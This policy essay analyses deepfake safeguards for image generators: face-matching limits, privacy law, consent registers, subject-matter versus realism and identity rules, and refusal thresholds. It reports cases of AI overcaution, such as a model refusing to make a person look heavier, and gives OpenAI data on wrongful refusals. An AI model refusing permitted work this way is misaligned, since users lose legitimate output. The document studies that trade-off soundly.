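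Adding everyone else to the gallery would produce too many false matches. With 8 billion people in the gallery and a false match rate of one in a million, each invented face would match about 8,000 people. To bring the share of invented faces that match somebody back to about 1%, the company would need a false match rate of around one in 800 billion. Face recognition confuses identical twins too often to come close to that rate.

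Privacy law would also prevent most companies from building such a gallery. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that uses biometric data to identify people needs their explicit consent or another specific exception. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV. Illinois requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before they scan someone's face geometry. People can sue companies that don't comply, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging tool.

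Checking faces against even a small gallery of consenting people raises a privacy question, because the system has to calculate an embedding for every face it checks. Someone in an uploaded photograph may never have used the service, and the uploader cannot consent for them. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim under Illinois law by a man who did not use Facebook, because the company could not identify him from the numbers it had calculated from his face. That reasoning should help a company that deletes the embedding when it finds no match, but it helps less if the company keeps the embedding to recognise the person later.

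These laws make it harder to protect private people from deepfakes, but most of those people are probably still better off with them, because software with a gallery large enough to recognise every victim could also identify any stranger in a photograph.

### What companies can check instead

The simplest substitute for checking whether someone is real is to assume that everyone in a photo-like upload is, as OpenAI did when it restricted such uploads at the launch of Sora 2. This protects private people better than any gallery of known faces, because a user normally has to upload a private person's likeness before the model can reproduce it. It doesn't protect people whose faces the model can produce from its training, or people who appear in uploaded drawings. It also stops users from editing pictures of themselves, unless the company applies it only to risky edits, such as removing clothing.

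Checking prompts for names mainly protects famous people and misses anyone whose photograph the user uploads without naming them. A name is also weak evidence of identity. For example, the invented official in the deepfake-warning experiments was called John Carter, which is also the name of many real men.

With a consent register, the system checks whether a face belongs to a particular person who has agreed, rather than to anyone in the world. This check, called verification, avoids the growth in false matches that comes with searching a large gallery of faces. Sora 2's characters feature was a register of this kind. OpenAI also ran classifiers on videos of real people to block non-consensual nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

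In principle, an opt-in register protects everyone who has not joined, because their likeness is not allowed. But the system can enforce this only if something else, such as an upload or a famous name, reveals that the person is real. If a text prompt happens to produce the face of an unregistered private person, the register contains nothing to compare it with.

YouTube's likeness detection lets people register their faces so that they can find imitations and object to them. YouTube opened the tool in October 2025 to creators in its revenue-sharing programme, who had to submit an identity document and a short video of their face. The system searches uploaded videos for that face and shows the creator possible matches, which the creator can ask YouTube to remove.

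Leaving the decision to the registered person makes false matches much easier to manage. Suppose a platform scans 10 million faces against 100,000 registered people, with the same false match rate of one in a million. If it automatically blocked every match, it would block about 950,000 faces wrongly. If it sent alerts instead, each registered person would receive about ten false ones, and people can usually tell quickly whether a video shows them.

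YouTube's likeness detection misses anyone who has not registered, and it cannot find pictures on other sites or in private messages. It also works only after a video has been made. Someone who fears being deepfaked has to give YouTube biometric data before the tool can help.

A platform that has a reported intimate image can search for copies of it instead of trying to recognize the face. Mai and colleagues describe perceptual hashes, compact fingerprints that match visually similar pictures. The hashes can find copies without anyone having to identify the victim, but they miss new pictures of her.

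### Invented faces that resemble people in the training data

A generator may reproduce a real face because it learned from that person's photographs. Mai and colleagues take their main evidence from Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024). *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* studied six sets of synthetic faces made for training face-recognition software. The researchers compared every synthetic picture with every photograph in the generator's training data, then examined the 1,500 most similar pairs for each set. Some synthetic faces were nearly copies, while others had a different pose or lighting but still seemed to show the same person.

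Almost every synthetic picture also had a training photograph that scored above a standard matching threshold, but chance alone could produce such matches. The threshold allowed a false match rate of one in 10,000, and one of the training sets, FFHQ, contains 70,000 photographs, so an unrelated face would match about seven of them.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also warn against relying on scores alone. They discarded high-scoring pairs of children because both software and people struggle to tell whether two pictures show the same child. The better evidence is the examples that several observers unanimously accepted, although these do not show how common the problem is. Some of these examples came from a dataset whose makers had already removed faces that scored too close to the training photographs, so filtering by score was not enough.

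Two other studies seem to disagree about how serious the problem is. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) found that, in the datasets it tested, a synthetic face's closest real match most often scored below 0.4, and treated this as enough separation. But a few copied faces in a large dataset would hardly affect the most common score. In *Have I Seen You?* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues identified which of seven real datasets a generator was trained on in 54.5% of cases, compared with about 14% for guessing. This shows that traces of the dataset remain, but not that anyone could recognise a person from those traces.

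General image generators learn from far larger and more varied collections. Mai and colleagues cite a study that tested 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated pictures in a model's training data and found only 109 near copies in its output. Near copies seem rare, but a new picture can show a recognisable person without copying a photograph.

### What researchers still have to solve

Mai and colleagues list the required degree of similarity as an open problem. Border agencies' thresholds don't solve it, because those agencies want to be almost certain that two pictures show the same person. A deepfake can harm a woman if her friends think it looks like her, even if a border gate would reject the match. Blended faces are even harder to classify. Grother shows a mixture of George W. Bush and Barack Obama that resembles both men, and a single threshold could count it as both or neither.

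Human judgement is a possible standard, but Mai and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which people's judgements of identity diverged from computed similarity. The experiment, Kang and colleagues' *If I Change Your Eyes, Are You Still You?*, used test pictures made without deep learning, so the result may not apply to current generators. It also matters whose judgement the software should match. Grother considers algorithms far better than people at comparing strangers, but says people may do better with someone they know well. The friends and colleagues who would recognise a victim are judging someone they know well.

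Forensic researchers have also studied features other than the face, such as skin marks, tattoos, and the patterns of knuckles and veins, and NIST has a separate test for tattoo searches. But Mai and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone has studied these features in synthetic images. They are probably less reliable there, because a generator that receives only a picture of someone's face has to invent the rest of the body. In that case, a missing birthmark would be poor evidence that the image shows somebody else.

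The same uncertainty affects add-on models of particular people. If a woman suspects that a model on a hosting site can produce intimate images of her, the site could generate samples and compare them with her photograph, but doing so might create new intimate images of her. Some methods can classify a model without generating images, but they detect broad categories such as CSAM, not individuals.

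Comparing her photograph directly with the model's weights might avoid this. Mai and colleagues cite research that partly reconstructed a person's training pictures from the weights of an add-on model alone. Nobody has yet turned this into a reliable test, and the woman would still have to give the site a photograph of herself.

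## Should model policies follow these tests instead of subject matter?

Realism and identifiability tests are useful in a model policy, but they are a poor substitute for rules about subject matter. A developer that relied only on the two tests would refuse a harmless photorealistic picture of a president waving, yet allow a diagram for making a weapon. It would refuse a great deal of satire if it considered only subject matter. It makes more sense to choose which test applies based on the subject, and to refuse a few subjects regardless of the test results.

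### Three designs

Under a policy based on subject matter alone, the developer lists forbidden subjects and refuses any picture that shows one. OpenAI's early policy for its DALL·E image generator came close to this. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reprints the policy, which limited users to "G-rated" images and banned subjects including nudity, violence, obscene gestures, politicians, protests and people with health problems. OpenAI also banned pictures of illegal activity, so the cartoon of an invented politician taking a bribe would have broken two rules.

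Under a policy based on realism and identity alone, a developer refuses photo-like pictures of identifiable people who have not consented and allows everything else. The developers discussed earlier all ban some subjects as well. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* includes a rule that applies regardless of realism and keeps real, known people out of the titles, keywords and prompts of AI-generated content.

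Under a mixed design, the developer identifies the subject first and then applies the test that suits it. One version, which the rest of this section uses, has four rules:

- For false accusations and other invented events, refuse pictures that are both photo-like and of an identifiable person.
- For sexual images of adults, refuse pictures of an identifiable person who has not consented, in any style.
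- For graphic violence, refuse photo-like pictures, whether or not the victim exists.
- For sexual content involving minors and instructions for making weapons, refuse every picture.

The EU's new bans are a legal example of a mixed design. They require both realism and identifiability for intimate images of adults, but their own wording requires neither for CSAM. OpenAI's 2025 image policy was also mixed. It generally allowed violence in fictional or artistic contexts but aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence "in certain contexts".

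The four rules above are stricter than EU law on sexual drawings of real adults. A legislature has to justify punishing somebody over a drawing, while a developer only has to decide whether its product should make one.

### The case for the tests

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI when the company relaxed its image rules in March 2025, argues against blanket refusals in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She says broad restrictions feel safest and easiest to policy writers because those writers rarely count the jokes, lessons and ideas that refusals prevent. Without clear guidelines, OpenAI's model had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. OpenAI has a commercial interest in refusing less, but her point about what refusals prevent is still a good one.

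The change mattered most for public figures. OpenAI had tried to prevent its DALL·E models from making any image of a public figure, then moved to an opt-out rule, partly to allow satire and political speech. It later made a similar change to its testing. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI says it began assessing the risk of harmful outcomes instead of simply matching pictures to a list of categories.

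Civil-liberties groups defend narrow rules for a different reason, to protect lawful speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accepts that protecting victims of NCII is a legitimate goal and notes that 48 states have laws against distributing it. It wants Congress to build on those laws instead of creating a property right in "replicas", because it expects such a right would stifle satire. Fight for the Future (2024), another digital rights group, endorsed the DEFIANCE Act because it would let victims of AI-generated NCII sue. In *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, Louk (2026) contrasts the fairly firm moral and legal consensus on NCII with the disputes over speech and intellectual property about other deepfakes.

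All of these arguments concern intimate images, so they support using the tests within a subject but not dropping subject matter altogether. A narrow definition is also not enough to satisfy EFF, which criticizes the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal system as a threat to free expression, privacy and due process.

In DiResta, Klonick and colleagues' *Consent in the Age of AI* (2026), the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles also wants rules aimed specifically at NCII. She warns that when companies ban sexual content in general, it tends to move to parts of the internet where nobody can control it. Her team interviewed 28 people from online communities that make sexual content with AI. Three described making NCII, and several others said they had turned down requests for it. Moderators told the team that they could defend a ban on NCII by pointing to their host's terms of service and the TAKE IT DOWN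 Act. The people who agreed to talk may be unusual, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common the abuse is. But the interviews suggest that some people who want explicit content will help enforce a rule against non-consensual content.

An identity test can also cover harm that a list of subjects misses. According to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #476* (2026), eight US senators wrote to six technology companies in January 2026 about sexualised "bikini" and "non-nude" images of people who had not consented. A ban on nudity does not cover these images, and a ban on all swimwear would also cover ordinary holiday photographs, so the rule needs to depend on who is shown.

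### Objections to the tests

A rule that covers only realistic content allows degrading cartoons of real people. Redmiles studied this problem by asking survey participants how acceptable they would find a sexual cartoon of them made by a stranger. A developer could ban every degrading picture of a real person, but it would then have to decide what counts as degrading. The free-speech organisation FIRE has criticised a law for using words such as "humiliating" and "degrading", which it considers highly subjective. FIRE fears that platforms will remove family beach photos to avoid penalties.

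A narrower answer is to drop the realism requirement only for sexual images, as the mixed design does. Human raters recognise sexual content fairly consistently, so this rule is easier to apply than a ban on degrading images. It still allows a cruel but non-sexual cartoon of a private person, though a platform may have reason to act later if somebody uses the cartoon for bullying.

Because software cannot recognise most private people, the identity test has to rely on other evidence that someone is real, such as an uploaded photograph or a tagged account. Renée DiResta, one of Redmiles's interviewers, describes a Meta feature that let people generate images of others by tagging their Instagram accounts. She recalls that Meta withdrew it after a creators' guild complained. A tag identifies somebody without face matching, so Meta could have asked the account holder for permission first. These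 checks do not help a private person whose likeness comes from an add-on model running on someone else's computer.

It is easy to make a cartoon look like a photo later, which is a serious problem for a policy that allows sexual drawings of real people. This matters less under the mixed design, which refuses those drawings.

Differences between national laws are harder to handle. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* explains that Texas's SB 20 prohibits explicit images of minors even when no actual minor is depicted, and that such broad laws may conflict with *Ashcroft*. Japan's child pornography law covers only images of real children. A developer serving both places can apply the strictest rule everywhere if little is lost by doing so, as with sexual content involving minors. Doing the same for political speech would be a mistake because the most restrictive government would in effect decide what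 people in every other country could draw. Rules on political pictures and adult nudity therefore need to vary by country.

Some subjects are dangerous in any style, and tests of realism and identifiability miss them. Instructions for making a weapon are as usable in a drawn diagram as in a realistic image, and the diagram shows nobody. OpenAI tested whether its Images 2.5 models could write answers to questions about biological and cyber risks inside a picture, and it applies a biological-risk policy to all their inputs and outputs. Hate symbols need a different test, based on context. In 2025 OpenAI allowed them in critical, educational or neutral contexts, provided that the picture did not clearly praise extremism. Realism and identifiability are therefore not enough on their own, but a mixed design can add whatever other tests its subjects require.

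### When to refuse an uncertain picture

Software can estimate only how likely a picture is to meet a test, so the developer has to choose a threshold. Let p be that probability, C the cost of refusing a picture that does not meet the test, and H the harm of approving one that does. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and approving has an expected cost of pH. The developer should refuse when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

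p > C / (C + H)

If H is 19 times C, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The developer should then refuse a picture that has a 6% chance of meeting the test, even though 94% of such refusals will be mistakes. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

A classifier's score is not necessarily a probability. In the earlier example of 100,000 uploads, only about 17% of the flagged pictures showed realistic children. Refusing them all is still worthwhile if a wrong approval does at least five times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Banning the users' accounts would be worthwhile only if that ratio were much larger.

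Neither C nor H has an objective value. The developer chooses both values, but wrong refusals hurt the user and wrong approvals mostly hurt the person depicted. C also depends on the subject, since wrongly refusing a political cartoon a week before an election does more harm than wrongly refusing one of a hundred joke portraits.

OpenAI's 2025 tests illustrate this trade-off. The company compared its image filters with and without an extra layer, in which the chat model could also refuse requests. On prompts from outside testers looking for weaknesses, the extra layer reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the layer would be worthwhile only if H were more than about five times C. If one request in a hundred were harmful, H would have to be more than about 500 times C.

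On easier prompts meant to reflect real use, however, the same layer reduced unsafe results by 0.3 percentage points and increased wrong refusals by 0.3 points. Tests made up of difficult prompts can therefore exaggerate how often a cautious system would annoy its users.

#### When the classifier is poor

Suppose 2% of the photo-like nudes users generate from text alone happen to resemble a real person closely enough to identify her, and software cannot tell which ones. Every picture then has the same probability p, 2%. A developer with a 5% threshold would approve all of them, including every harmful one, while a developer with a 1% threshold would refuse them all.

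If a developer cannot distinguish real people from invented ones, it is really deciding whether to allow photo-like nudity at all. This is the best argument for subject-matter rules. Such a developer should openly ban or permit these images instead of announcing an identity rule it cannot enforce. Grok's rule about imaginary adults failed partly for this reason.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that some moderation tools are cautious, with high precision but low recall. Such tools suit a developer that considers wrong refusals a very serious problem, but they are poorly suited to subjects where H is many times C.

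#### When harm does not depend on the test

The formula assumes that a picture does no harm if it fails the test. If a picture does the same harm whether it passes or fails, p drops out of the calculation and the developer should refuse whenever H is greater than C. Even a perfect classifier would not change that decision, because the test result has no bearing on the harm.

The result can be the same when harm depends only partly on realism. Suppose a photo-like sexual picture of a real woman does 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, and a cartoon of her does a quarter as much harm as the photo-like picture. The cartoon still does almost five times as much harm as wrongly refusing it would. These numbers are invented, but a developer who believes realism makes a sexual image much worse can still have good reason to refuse the drawing. The case for refusing a political cartoon is weaker,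 because the cartoon usually does less harm and refusing it does more.

### The designs compared

The table applies the three designs to the four test images and to two other subjects. It assumes that bribery and adult nudity are on the developer's list of forbidden subjects, that no real person shown has consented, and that explicit material is legal for adults where the user lives.

| Subject and design | Photo-like, real person | Photo-like, invented person | Cartoon, real person | Cartoon, invented person |
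|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery: subject matter alone | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bribery: two tests alone | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Bribery: mixed | Refuse | Allow with a label | Allow | Allow |
| Adult nudity: subject matter alone | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Adult nudity: two tests alone | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Adult nudity: mixed | Refuse | Allow for adults, if nothing suggests a real person | Refuse if sexualised | Allow for adults |
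| Sexual content involving minors: subject matter alone | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sexual content involving minors: two tests alone | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Sexual content involving minors: mixed | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

For bribery, the mixed design and the two tests differ only over the label. For nudity, they differ over the cartoon of a real person. The phrase "if sexualised" allows caricatures that use nakedness to mock someone, though moderators will sometimes disagree about which drawings count as sexualised.

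The photorealistic nude of an invented adult is the hardest case. A developer might allow it when the request contains no name, tag or uploaded photograph, but some of the generated faces will still resemble real people. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how often such resemblances occur, and a cautious developer could reasonably refuse these requests.

The mixed design prohibits sexual content involving minors in all four columns because neither test identifies a version that is safe to make. A real child cannot consent, whatever the style, and a picture of an invented child may still encourage abuse and is illegal in several countries even as a drawing. An exception for drawings would also depend on software that distinguishes stylised children from realistic ones, a task OpenAI's 2024 classifier performed badly.

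Refusing also does unusually little harm. Hardly any legitimate project needs a generated picture of this kind, and the rule does not stop anyone from making ordinary pictures of children or writing about abuse. Even if drawings do much less harm than photo-like pictures, they probably still do more harm than refusing does. The rule will sometimes block a picture of an adult who looks young, and occasionally a serious work of art, but both losses are small by comparison.

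OpenAI has treated sexual content involving minors the same way across its products. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version of the company's rules for model behaviour, which fully prohibited only this category of content. The rules allowed models to translate or summarise other sensitive material that a user supplied, but not this.

### Generation or distribution

A developer can refuse to make a picture, or a platform can act once somebody shares it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their comparison favours acting later, when the caption and audience show what the picture is for. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) replies that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the surrounding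 system or where people use it, so ruling out either approach is unhelpful.

The reply is more convincing, because the best stage to intervene depends on the subject. The photo-like picture of the real politician taking a bribe does little harm until somebody presents it as news, and by then a platform can read the caption. Refusing to generate it is therefore the most debatable entry in the bribery rows. A developer could allow the picture with a provenance mark and leave the rest to platforms. But the audit by Rijsbosch and her colleagues showed that platforms often miss such marks, so refusing is the safer choice until platforms read them reliably.

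Some bullying can only be identified after an image is distributed. OpenAI acknowledges that users may harass someone with pictures whose meaning only the target would understand, such as a private joke about an injury. No classifier could detect the harassment from the picture, so the company relies on people to report it.

Waiting is much worse for sexual images, because it makes the victim responsible for stopping the harm. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan and Jo, 2026) describes platforms' reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome for survivors, and calls for changes to the platforms' design. Redmiles points out that a victim must also learn that the picture exists before she can report it. Some sites specialise in hosting NCII or have no interest in removing it, so a report there achieves nothing.

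Platforms that want to help often take the reporter's word that she is in the picture and did not consent, so she does not have to prove it. Activists have abused such systems by mass-reporting sex workers' consensual content, though Redmiles says other signals usually reveal these campaigns. Refusing to generate the picture avoids the dispute, but it also turns away the occasional adult who wants an explicit picture of herself.

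Refusing to generate an image works only on services that choose to refuse, so careful policies at large developers will not close the services that comply. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put a face onto a nude image, and 70% complied. They also cite a report that nudification websites receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month.

Redmiles would therefore also target the money behind tools built for NCII, and the ordinary companies that help them look respectable. Some nudification sites let visitors sign in with a Google or Facebook account, and others have advertised on large platforms or appeared in app stores. She suggests that companies test such apps themselves instead of trusting the forms developers fill in. The tests can use a picture with the face covered, to avoid creating a new victim.

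Under the European Union's ban on nudification systems, providers should prevent foreseeable abuse before release and correct misuse that people later observe or report. A complaint that leads one platform to remove a picture can also oblige the provider to fix the system that made it.
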